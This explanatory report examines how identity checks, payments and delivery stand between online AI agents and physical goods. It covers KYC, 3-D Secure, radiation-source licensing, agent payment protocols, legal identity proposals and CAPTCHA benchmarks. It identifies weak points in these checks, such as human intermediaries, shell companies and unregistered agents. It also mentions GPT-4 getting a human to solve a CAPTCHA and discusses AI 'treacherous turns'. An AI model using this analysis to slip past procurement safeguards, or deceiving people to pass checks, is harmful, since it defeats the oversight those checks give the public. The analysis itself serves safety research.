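# Identity Checks, Payments and Delivery as Barriers Between Online AI Agents and Physical Goods

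## The steps of an online order and the checks at each step

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions online, such as filling in forms and placing orders, with little step-by-step direction. Such agents already shop for people. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Meta's Muse agent within 40 days, and that purchases made through it averaged more than $200. Goods arrive only after a website has let the buyer in, a bank has accepted a customer, a seller has agreed to supply the goods and a carrier has found the address, and somebody can refuse at most of these steps. These refusals matter for AI safety because an agent, or a person misusing one, would need physical goods to cause many kinds of physical harm.

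Agents have no money, rights or liabilities of their own, as Birch notes, so a purchase is made through the account of a principal, the person or company the agent acts for. Cryptocurrency may weaken the checks on that principal because it can move money without a bank. A human intermediary may also weaken them by knowingly or unknowingly providing another buyer with an identity, an account, an address or physical labour.

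How much protection the checks provide depends heavily on the goods. Someone buying a laptop from a general retailer goes through the same sequence of steps as someone buying a radiation source from its manufacturer, but has to answer almost entirely different questions.

### A laptop from a general retailer

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a laptop purchase as its example. The user's agent receives a request, finds the merchant's agent, exchanges proof of identity with it, waits while the merchant's agent checks stock, pays within the user's limits, and gets a confirmation as delivery begins. In practice, the user's agent may well find an ordinary website built for people instead of a merchant's agent. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one large AI assistant sent purchases back to the merchant's own checkout when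 it scaled back its in-chat checkout in March 2026.

**Opening an account.** The retailer's website may begin with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit people and stop automated programs. The visitor types distorted text, picks out images or drags a puzzle piece into place, and the site checks the result against its own answer key. It sometimes also checks how the visitor moved the mouse. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes sites placing the test before search, login, signup or checkout when traffic looks like an automated crawler's. A CAPTCHA involves no identity record, and any human should pass. But *CAPTA* (2026), a study of how to identify the AI model behind an agent, notes that agents can now solve some of these tests unaided.

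Some retailers block agents even earlier. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent two automated visitors that openly identified themselves to 555 merchant sites. Neither could read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%), and the share was 29% among retail sites. Of four merchants the researchers studied closely, three refused the self-identified visitors at their offer pages, but an AI assistant working in a person's own browser, with that person approving each step, could read all three. This suggests that the barrier mainly affects agents that identify themselves, though three sites observed from one location in Ontario are weak evidence.

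**Proving identity.** A retailer selling a laptop usually asks for an email address and a delivery address. The more serious identity check took place at the buyer's bank, possibly years earlier. The law requires banks and some other businesses to identify their customers, a process called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), generally requires a US bank to obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. The bank then verifies these against a document such as a passport, or against outside records such as those of a credit-reporting agency, and compares the customer with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. It must reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, but may finish verifying within a reasonable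 time after the account opens.

*Beyond the Sum* (2025), an early paper on agents as economic actors, called these requirements a fundamental barrier because they assume government identification, a physical address and a phone number, and typically need a human to step in. That description fits an agent trying to open its own account, but the requirements matter much less for an agent spending from an account its user has already opened.

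When the buyer pays, two checks link the order to the bank's records. The older one is the Address Verification Service, in which the seller sends the billing address to the bank that issued the card. According to Verifi's *Chargebacks & Disputes FAQ*, the bank typically compares only the house number and postcode with its own record, then sends back a code. Verifi says the service covers cardholders in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Worldline's *Address verification service* says that it is optional for issuers and that more countries adopt it each year.

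An address mismatch does not by itself stop an order. The issuer decides whether to authorise the payment separately from the address comparison, as Worldline explains, and the seller chooses what to do with the result code. Mastercard's *Address Verification Service* describes a payment gateway that accepts the order, rejects it, or holds it for the seller to decide manually. Chase's *AVS and card verification codes* describes the three- or four-digit code on the card as another input to the same decision. The address being checked is the one where card statements go, which may differ from the laptop's delivery address.

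The newer check is 3-D Secure, in which the card issuer can ask the cardholder to confirm a payment. EMVCo, which maintains the specification, says its purpose is to verify that the buyer is the card's legitimate user. Odom describes two routes in *Optimising online payment authentication with EMV 3-D Secure*. In the first, the issuer assesses the risk in real time and approves without asking anyone. In the second, the cardholder must enter a one-time passcode or approve the payment in a banking app. An agent's order can therefore go through on the first route without any human noticing, while the second normally alerts the cardholder.

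European data suggest that this kind of confirmation reduces the fraud it was designed to prevent. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication and sellers often don't use it (EBA, 2025). Cross-border sales differ from domestic ones in other ways too, so authentication probably does not explain the whole gap.

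Neither check was designed for agents. In September 2026, a group of banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The industry is responding with delegated credentials, which are payment tokens or signed permissions that let an agent spend from a verified person's account within set limits. EMVCo (2026) has published a draft framework under which sellers and issuers could look up what a consumer authorised, including budgets that cover several purchases.

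**Acceptance by the seller.** Customer screening is a seller's check that a buyer is real, legitimate and entitled to the product. A general retailer focuses almost entirely on the first two, mostly using software, because its main concern is whether the payment will be reversed. It has little reason to check whether a buyer is entitled to own an ordinary product such as a laptop. *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) describes a service that lets merchants approve, decline or flag an order before they process the payment, with separate rules for orders placed by AI agents.

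Sellers of more sensitive goods carry out further checks. They compare the parties to a sale with government lists of people and companies they are not allowed to supply (denied-party screening), and they ask what the product will be used for, where and by whom (an end-use check).

**Dispatch, carriage and handover.** The warehouse checks the parcel against the order, and the carrier checks the address against the label. Proof of delivery is the carrier's record that the parcel arrived, often a scan, sometimes with a signature or photograph. In de Valois-Franklin and colleagues' classification, a scan can support a claim about a delivery event and its time. It does not establish who took the parcel indoors or whether that person was connected to the payment card.

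### A radiation source from its manufacturer

Suppose the same agent tries to order a radiation source, a piece of radioactive material used in hospitals and industry, from a US manufacturer. The eCFR's *Transfer of byproduct material* requires the manufacturer to first verify that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material ordered. ("Byproduct material" is a legal term that includes most radioactive material made in reactors.) A website account and a valid card are therefore not enough, because the buyer must also be recorded as a licence holder by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state agency.

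The seller may verify a licence by reading a copy, relying on the buyer's written certification, consulting a service that compiles official records, or getting confirmation from the issuing agency. The first two methods are weaker because they rely on documents the buyer supplies. For the larger quantities in categories 1 and 2, the NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) requires the seller, except in emergencies, to use the NRC's licence verification system or contact the authority that issued the licence.

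For category 1 material, the seller must also verify that the buyer is allowed to receive it at the requested delivery location. The laptop order has no such check, and the seller ships to whatever address the buyer enters. The same part of the regulations also covers physical protection of the material in transit.

Neither transfer rule deals with payment. A thief with a working card might get the laptop, but the source should not go to anyone without a licence, even if they are honest and able to pay.

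### Prevention, delay and attribution

A check can prevent a purchase, delay it, or leave evidence for attribution (working out later who was behind the purchase). Most checks can do more than one of these.

| Check | How it can prevent | How it can delay | What it leaves for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | The page stays closed without a correct answer | By a few moments | Traces of how the visitor answered |
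| KYC check | The bank refuses or closes the account | The bank restricts the account while it verifies | Identity details, which a US bank keeps for five years after closure |
| Card address matching | The seller rejects a mismatch | The seller holds the order for a manual decision | A response code |
| 3-D Secure | The payment fails without a confirmation the issuer has asked for | The order waits for the cardholder | Transaction and device data |
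| Customer screening | The seller declines the order | The seller asks for more verification | The seller's order file |
| Licence verification | The seller may not transfer the material without it | The seller waits for the issuing agency | Documents, which the seller keeps for three years in categories 1 and 2 |
| Proof of delivery | It cannot | It cannot | A delivery event and its time |

How much a delay helps depends on what someone does with the time. For example, an order held for review ships the next morning if the reviewer sees nothing odd about it.

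Much of the current work on agents is about attribution. *CAPTA* uses the CAPTCHA step to identify the model behind an agent, so the step can provide evidence even as it becomes less effective as a barrier. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, began in November 2026 to give them more evidence to contest chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment that the cardholder disputes.

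Birch splits the merchant's question of who placed an order into three: which agent placed it, whom the agent acts for, and whether that principal really told it to buy. An ordinary card record names an account holder, which partly answers the second question but not the other two. If the account holder is a human intermediary, investigators reach the intermediary first and may get no further. A trail that ends at a real person deters a buyer only if the buyer expects investigators to follow it.

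### Several checks on one identity

The six or seven rows of that table may not be separate barriers to an improper order, because some checks may rely on the same information. Suppose, for illustration, that four checks each stop half of all improper orders. If they work independently, one improper order in sixteen gets through (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). But if the last three only use the same file as the first, an order that passes the first passes all of them, and one in two gets through.

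The laptop order is much closer to the second case. The bank verified a person and stored an address. Address matching compares the order with that address, 3-D Secure sends its request to that person's phone, and the seller's software assesses an order in that person's name. If that person lets another buyer use their identity, the results agree because they all describe the same customer. None of these checks establishes whether the customer is the one who wants the laptop. Banking rules in the eCFR also let one bank rely, under certain conditions, on another institution's identification of the same customer.

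Fraudsters can manipulate legitimate users into authenticating a payment themselves, and the EBA reports that this type of fraud is rising. Payers bore about 85% of losses on fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, mainly because scams had tricked them into starting the transfer. In these cases, authentication can work as designed without preventing the fraud.

Companies raise the same problem. A front company hides the real buyer, and its beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Birch warns that if an agent's chain of authority starts with a shell company, the agent's signed credential is only "a well-signed statement about nobody". Adding signatures further down the chain would not reveal who owns the company.

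A check adds another barrier only if it uses a different record or involves a different person with a reason to object. Confirming a radiation licence with the issuing agency meets this test, because the seller no longer relies only on the buyer's own papers. The check still depends heavily on how carefully the agency granted the licence. If an applicant deceived the agency, the licence, the register and the approved address would all match even though they were wrong.

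### Where the evidence comes from

Very little evidence about these checks comes from agents buying physical goods, partly because payment records often do not distinguish an agent's order from its user's. EMVCo is still only considering a standard signal that an agent took part in a card transaction. Research on agents also tends to stop before delivery. The workflow that Lin and colleagues set out ends as delivery begins. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues never opened a cart, because even harmless-looking steps can reserve scarce stock or create customer records. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agent commerce, concentrates on blockchain and software-to-software payments and excludes traditional payment systems.

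The remaining evidence consists of legal analysis, benchmarks that test agents on single steps such as CAPTCHAs, and a much larger body of material about people. Researchers have tried to form companies without proving who owns them, investigators have gone undercover to buy regulated goods, and prosecutors and regulators have years of files on fraud, export violations and parcels. Much of this material predates capable agents, and the people in it could do things that software cannot, such as sign for a box.

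How well this evidence applies to agents depends on the check. A licence register gives the same answer no matter who submits the request, so a weakness that a human investigator found there should also hold for an agent. Results that depended on a phone conversation, appearing in person at a counter or a fear of prison are a less reliable guide, and could overstate or understate how well the check would stop an agent.

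## Legal analysis of whose name an AI agent buys in

An AI agent has to buy in someone else's name because it has no legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, owe money, make contracts and be sued. Humans, companies and some other organisations have legal personality. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality" in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024).

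This prevents an agent from opening its own bank account, but not from placing an order that its user has to pay for.

### Why an agent cannot be a bank's customer

Under the customer identification program, US banks must collect details that only a person or an organisation can supply. The rule in the eCFR normally requires an individual to give a residential or business street address and a taxpayer number, though foreigners may give a passport number instead of a taxpayer number. A company gives a place of business and can prove that it exists with articles of incorporation or a business licence. An agent has none of these, and if it enters a person's details, the bank's file describes that person.

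Under the US rules, when an individual opens an account for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club", the individual is also treated as the customer, according to the definition reproduced by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators. The definition was not written with software in mind, but the same reasoning would make a human who opens an account for an agent the bank's customer. In FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance*, US regulators point out that banks have other duties besides identifying customers, such as reporting suspicious activity.

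The European Union will have stricter rules under its anti-money-laundering Regulation, available on EUR-Lex. Banks will have to collect a person's full names, place and date of birth, nationalities and usual residence. For a company, they will have to collect its legal form, registered office and legal representatives, and look for its beneficial owners. They will generally have to verify all this before the relationship begins, whereas a US bank may finish after the account opens. A bank that cannot complete the checks will have to turn the customer away and consider reporting the case. Most of the Regulation applies from 10 July 2027, according to Shufti Pro's *EU AMLR Compliance Guide*.

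The Regulation is less clear about an agent that uses its user's existing account. A bank must identify "any person purporting to act on behalf of the customer" and verify that the customer authorised them. Software is not a person, so this requirement might apply to the company operating the agent, or to nobody. A bank must also carry out its checks when it doubts that it is dealing with the customer or an authorised person, but an agent would trigger these checks only if something about its behaviour raised that doubt.

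Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the legal principal in conventional finance is still a human or an institution. Gong contrasts this with public blockchains, where a program can control a wallet, including one holding stablecoins, without anyone opening an account for it.

### Whose contract an agent's order becomes

US contract law covered purchases by software long before capable AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is law in the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14 of the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. An order for a laptop can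 therefore be a valid contract even if the agent placed it while the user slept and nobody at the retailer looked at it.

Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, while section 9 deals with whose contract it is. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The party relying on the record may prove this in any way, such as by showing that a security procedure worked. The drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool, and a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Someone who gives an agent a card and tells it to buy a laptop therefore owes the price. If that person claims that a hacker placed the order, the seller may need evidence that it came from them.

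Under the Act, a human buyer who mistypes a quantity on a seller's automated site can undo the order if the site gave no chance to correct the error. The buyer must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This protection covers only errors that individuals make, so if the buyer's own agent orders ten laptops instead of one, the buyer has to rely on the contract's terms or the general law of mistake.

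Outside the United States, UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law offers a more explicit rule, though it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties may agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular action, and cannot disown it just because the result was unexpected.

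An optional Article 8 would soften this by preventing the seller from relying on an action that the user had no reason to expect, if the seller knew or should have known that the user had no reason to expect it. A retailer that receives an order for 1,000 laptops from an ordinary household might be in that position. Businesses that don't want to wait for legislation can write such rules into their own contracts, using wording from the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

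Lawyers use "attribution" more narrowly than investigators do, to mean deciding whose act an order legally is. That person may not be the one who wanted the goods. UNCITRAL notes that the person who used the system may well have been acting for someone else, and leaves that relationship to the ordinary law of agency. Like an investigation, the legal rule can therefore identify only a human intermediary.

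### A delegated card payment, step by step

Because an agent cannot hold the account itself, the payment industry is building ways for it to spend from someone else's. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains how Cloudflare, which carries and filters website traffic, checks agents for merchants under the Visa and Mastercard schemes. When these checks are combined with ordinary card practice, a delegated payment works roughly as follows.

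1. **The bank verifies the person.** It identifies the customer when it opens the account. When the customer later links the card to an agent, the card issuer can ask for a fresh confirmation, such as a passcode.
2. **The card becomes a token.** The card network replaces the card number with a substitute number, which it can restrict to a particular use. The agent can pay with the token without ever holding the real card number.
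3. **The cardholder signs limits.** These might include a maximum price, a list of sellers and an expiry date. An electronic signature makes later changes to the limits detectable.
4. **The merchant checks the agent's signature.** The agent's developer has already registered it with the card network, which publishes the agent's public key (a number that anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one). The agent signs its requests to the merchant's site, and Cloudflare checks them against that key.
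5. **The issuer decides, and can revoke.** It approves or declines the payment as it would any other. It can later cancel the token, which cuts off the agent but leaves the card working.

In step 4, Cloudflare confirms that the request carries a signature that has not expired; in Lohe and Allen's example, it lasts an hour. It looks for a one-time code that it has not seen recently, so that nobody can copy and resend a genuine request. It also reads a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying, which lets a merchant admit agents to its catalogue but not its checkout. Finally, it tests the signature mathematically against the published key.

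A valid signature is good evidence that the request came from whoever holds the registered agent's key and that nobody altered it on the way. It is much weaker evidence of the cardholder's identity, because all the later steps depend on the bank's identity check in step 1. If the bank accepted someone under a false identity, the network would still issue that person a genuine token.

The limits in step 3 also protect the cardholder's money better than they protect the public. They can stop an agent from overspending or buying from an unfamiliar shop. But price is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is, and a cardholder who wants something dangerous will set limits that allow it. Revoking a token stops the next payment but does not recall a parcel that has already shipped.

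### How the main schemes differ

The schemes from Visa, Mastercard, Google and EMVCo cover different parts of this sequence. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* starts from much the same three questions as Birch, about the agent, its user and the user's instructions. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* makes checking the agent's signature the merchant's main task. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes how the merchant, or a company such as Cloudflare, compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. The signature's value therefore depends heavily on how carefully Visa approves agents.

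Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same signing method, Web Bot Auth, but Mastercard keeps its own directory of registered agents. Lohe and Allen report that American Express also plans to build on the method. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Consumer Choice at the Center of Agent Pay* (2026), Chiro Aikat, a co-president of Mastercard's US business, expects control, along with trust, loyalty and ease of use, to help determine whether consumers adopt shopping agents.

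Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the payment itself. Mao and colleagues describe it as a layer on top of card-type and blockchain payments, in which agents negotiate over a "payment intent", a machine-readable description of the payment they want to make. They found no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026.

EMVCo's draft framework addresses a gap in the card system, where merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer told an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

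| Scheme | Main purpose | What another party could check | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Recognising approved agents on merchants' sites | The agent's signature, its link to a consumer, and whether it is browsing or paying | Published specification with sample code |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The same | The same, using Mastercard's directory | Published documentation |
| Google AP2 | Negotiating and settling agents' payments | A machine-readable description of the intended payment | Little adoption in early 2026 |
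| EMVCo framework | Sharing the consumer's authorisation within the card system | What the consumer allowed the agent to do | Draft that EMVCo released for comment in 2026 |

These schemes may well coexist for years. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because that probably won't happen. Coexistence weakens security, because a merchant that accepts agents from several registries is only as well protected as the loosest registry's admission rules allow.

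The industry is also still working out how to handle a properly signed order. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Turn Permission Into Payments’ New Control Point* (2026) describes agentic commerce as a new type of transaction that has arrived before the industry has finished its rules for accepting it.

### What "Know Your Agent" checks add

A KYC check identifies the account holder. "Know Your Agent" (KYA) is the industry's name for checks that establish which software agent is acting, who built or runs it, whom it acts for and what it may do. Unlike KYC, KYA is a commercial practice, not an established legal duty. In September 2026, the payments company Ant International said it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a common KYA framework (PYMNTS, *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework*, 2026). The framework is meant to make agent payments simpler for service providers, agent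 platforms and marketplaces while keeping strong safeguards (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

KYA would be most useful after something has gone wrong. An investigator could use a KYA record to trace the agent's developer as well as the account holder, and the developer may have logs of what the user asked for. The network could also remove a misbehaving agent from its directory so that participating merchants stop accepting it.

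Registration is much less useful as a barrier while merchants also accept orders from agents that don't identify themselves. A small test by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues suggested that merchants may turn away agents that declare what they are but still admit an assistant working in a person's own browser. An agent that wants to avoid scrutiny then has little reason to register. The card networks hope to change this by making registration the easier way in. Cloudflare, for example, plans a ready-made rule that would let a site admit registered agents while blocking most other automated traffic.

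Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the permission had the authority to do so. For example, an employee might register an agent correctly and link it to a company card they had no right to delegate, and every signature would still be valid.

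A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show that a unique human stands behind an account, without revealing which one. The best-known example is World ID, which people get by having their irises scanned. If agents carried such credentials, a website could limit each human to a few agents, which would make mass registration harder. But a seller of physical goods would learn very little about the buyer. The credential contains no name to put on a licence or check against a sanctions list, and a willing human could lend theirs to someone else's agent.

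### Proposals to give agents an identity of their own

Some legal scholars have looked for ways to give AI agents a legal identity that would let them own property and make contracts without using a person's name for each transaction.

#### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US company law may already allow something close to this. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. A person would form an LLC as its only member, commit it in the operating agreement to follow the decisions of a piece of software, and then withdraw. If the company survived, the software would in effect control a legal person with its own property and contracts.

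Lawyers disagree about whether the company would survive. A uniform act that several states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, reply that neither the wording nor the purpose of the statutes supports an ownerless company. It is also unclear who could enforce or amend the operating agreement of a company with no members. Even if Bayern is right about the current law, a legislature could prohibit such companies with a short amendment.

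The bank may be a bigger obstacle than company law. Under the EU Regulation on EUR-Lex, a bank that cannot find a company's beneficial owner must record that fact and identify the company's senior managers, who must be natural persons. The bank would have nobody to identify at a memberless company run entirely by software, so it would apparently have to refuse the account.

US law is less clear-cut. The identification rule in the eCFR lets a bank verify a company from its documents, and requires it to look into the individuals who control the account only if that fails. A separate rule on beneficial ownership generally requires banks to identify at least one individual who controls a company customer, so a company run by software would need to name a human as its controller. Field tests are needed to show how often banks and company-formation agents insist on this.

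#### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but the law would require identifiable humans to own it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Existing corporations don't fit this role well, partly because some jurisdictions, such as Delaware, require directors to be natural persons.

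A digital certificate would tie each action to the company, or A-corp. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions to other agents, such as authority to buy from one supplier. An action without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's. A seller could therefore trace any valid order to an A-corp and then to its owners.

Arbel and colleagues want the A-corp to solve two identity problems. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's action to a human principal, which they compare to know-your-customer (KYC) checks. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart from one another, so that the law can penalise the right one. They expect thick identity to develop through incentives. Agents need money and computing power to reach almost any goal, so an AI managing an A-corp would share control only with agents that have the same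 goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their assets and disappear. Those that survived would avoid breaking the law because paying damages would reduce their resources.

For physical procurement, the thin part matters more and is easier to believe. A named owner would give a seller someone to screen and an investigator someone to question. The thick part is a prediction about how a market would settle in the long run, and it works best for agents that expect to keep trading. Losing its company's assets afterwards would matter much less to an agent that needs only one shipment to reach its goal. The article also discusses "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until misbehaving becomes worthwhile, and the worry that A-corps could help AI systems accumulate economic power.

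#### A registry tied to a responsible person

Blycha and colleagues propose keeping AI agents as property instead of making them legal persons or giving them companies. Each AI system would be recorded as an object in a legal registry and linked to one or more identified people or companies. The agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each action against them before it goes ahead. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority, a power the paper calls a legal kill switch.

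The registry would record who is responsible for an agent, which payment protocols leave open, as well as which key the agent signs with. But it would be a large undertaking. Governments would have to recognise the registry, and someone would have to turn legislation and contracts into terms that software can apply. The architecture also still needs empirical validation, which Blycha and colleagues list among their open questions.

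#### Registration binds those who register

All of these registration proposals have trouble with people who stay outside them. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption of A-corps will not be enough and turn to legal mandates. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and recommend that organisations admit only registered agents.

A registration mandate helps only if someone must refuse unregistered buyers. The radiation-source rules require the manufacturer to verify the buyer's licence, but a laptop retailer has no comparable duty to ask whether its customer is an agent. If an unregistered agent orders through a human's ordinary account, the retailer sees what appears to be a human customer and may not think to check an agent registry. Registration would therefore probably add the most protection where sellers of sensitive goods already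 have to verify their buyers, and the least in general retail.

### Who is answerable, and whether anyone would notice

UNCITRAL's distinction between attribution and authentication marks the limit of this kind of analysis. Attribution connects an automated system's output to a person instead of to the system, while authentication verifies that a message came from a particular person.

If someone opens a bank account with another person's documents and has an agent use it to order a laptop, the law is fairly clear that the impostor is responsible for the order and that the agent cannot be. The bank may still have followed its rules, because the US standard is a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity, which can be false. Statutes can't show whether the bank would have spotted the documents or the retailer would have found the order odd, because that depends on how well their staff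 and software perform in practice.

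## Benchmarks of AI agents on CAPTCHAs and identity checks

Whether a check stops an agent depends partly on what the agent can do. Researchers measure agents' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Most of the relevant benchmarks cover CAPTCHAs, because a puzzle is easy to put on a test page and mark automatically. Identity checks are harder to reproduce in a test, and there is much less evidence on them.

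### Puzzle scores in 2025

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as dragging a piece into place, clicking icons in order and counting objects. It leaves out distorted text and simple picture sorting because ordinary image-recognition software could already solve those. Humans solved 93.3% of the puzzles, the best agent solved 40.0%, and the next best agents solved 25%. The best agent combined OpenAI's o3 model with Browser Use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser.

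The ranking of the agents is uncertain. Each agent went through the CAPTCHA types once, and most of the scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per agent. The difference between 40% and 25% would then be only three puzzles. The gap between agents and humans is much too large to be explained by such a small sample.

The software around a model also greatly affects its score. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reports 46.8% on the same benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Across three models, its specialised agent beat a standard browser agent running the same model by 21 to 26 percentage points. A model with a low score may therefore still be able to do the task.

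A pass rate for single attempts may also understate an agent's chances, because a site may offer a new puzzle after a failure. An agent that passes 40% of the time would pass at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that can't drag objects will fail every dragging puzzle. A site can also count failures and block the visitor. The scores also exclude help from people, but in a 2023 safety test GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

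### Which puzzles agents meet on real sites

An average over 20 CAPTCHA types gives a rare puzzle the same weight as a common one. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *MirrorCAPTCHA*. They sent an agent to look for CAPTCHAs on the login and registration pages of 10,000 popular, accessible websites, and it found them on 2,095. They sorted these CAPTCHAs into 18 types and assembled 1,000 puzzles. They then estimated how often an agent would meet each type by simulating a visitor who follows random links between sites.

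The main score is a weighted pass rate:

weighted pass rate = Σ pᵢ × (Sᵢ / Nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the estimated share of encounters that involve type *i*, and the agent solved Sᵢ of the Nᵢ puzzles of that type.

Two puzzle types make up 71% of the weighting. In both, the visitor must pick out the squares of a grid that contain some object, such as a bus or traffic lights. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 64% of the grids with nine separate pictures but only 15% of the grids that divide one picture into 16 squares. Its weighted pass rate was 40.2%, the best of any commercial model tested. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on 370,000 synthetic puzzles reached 49.6%, a lead due entirely to its better results on the 16-square grids.

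Many of the failures were near misses. On the 16-square grids, Gemini's selections scored 70% on a measure of overlap with the correct squares, but it got the whole grid right only 15% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy per square could raise the pass rate sharply. Some of the zeros were caused by the agents' software rather than their models. The software controlling four of the seven agents could not click or drag at a chosen point inside an image, so those agents automatically failed six CAPTCHA types, though these carry only 8% of the weight.

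The weights are a rough guide because they count visits to sites that have a CAPTCHA, not how often visitors are shown one. A busy site that seldom shows its CAPTCHA therefore counts for too much. The survey also covered logins and registrations, which an agent using its principal's existing shop account might never need to complete. The benchmark appeared in July 2026 but tested models from 2025, so it is better evidence of which puzzles are common than of how well current agents solve them.

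### Checking how the agent solved the puzzle

Song and colleagues tested eight newer models on ten types of puzzle in *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"). Each agent looked at a page, acted on it, saw the result and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or steps.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time. They surrounded the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading content, made the puzzle harder, or checked the agent's actions as well as its answer. In the last case, an agent passed only if its answer was correct and its recorded actions fitted how the puzzle was supposed to work. For example, if a puzzle required dragging a piece, the record would have to show a plausible drag.

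| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The averages for clean and cluttered pages cover all ten types, those for the harder puzzles cover five, and those for the process checks cover eight. The other three models scored between 9% and 20% on clean pages.

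The best agent scored 90% on a clean page, close to the 93.3% that humans scored on Luo and colleagues' puzzles. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a plain puzzle no longer separates people from the strongest agents very well. Distorted text, the classic CAPTCHA, hardly separates them at all. Four of the five models in the table transcribed it perfectly, and Grok 4 scored 98%.

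Process checks affected scores much more than clutter did. Opus 4.6 had solved 88.0% of puzzles of the same eight types when only the answer counted. If it found the right answer equally often in the process-checked runs, the checks rejected nearly three in four of its correct answers. Its score on one slider puzzle fell from 98% to 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell less and ended up higher than Opus 4.6's, so producing an acceptable sequence of actions seems to be a partly separate skill from working out the answer.

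It is unclear how well this result applies to live websites. Song and colleagues wrote their own rules for an acceptable process, and their benchmark does not reproduce commercial services' full bot detection. A commercial service has more information about each visitor, but it has to admit real customers who use a trackpad badly, have a tremor or rely on assistive software. It might therefore have to tolerate some behaviour that the benchmark's rules reject.

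### Later models and specialised solvers

The models in *HLL* predate Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so its scores probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. Evidence on later models is mostly anecdotal and includes some surprising failures. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press account of a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. Asked to find the shape that didn't match the others, the model went over the same images until the challenge expired. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) also reported that a CAPTCHA had stumped an agent in Anthropic's tests. A single failure is weak evidence of how often such a model would pass.

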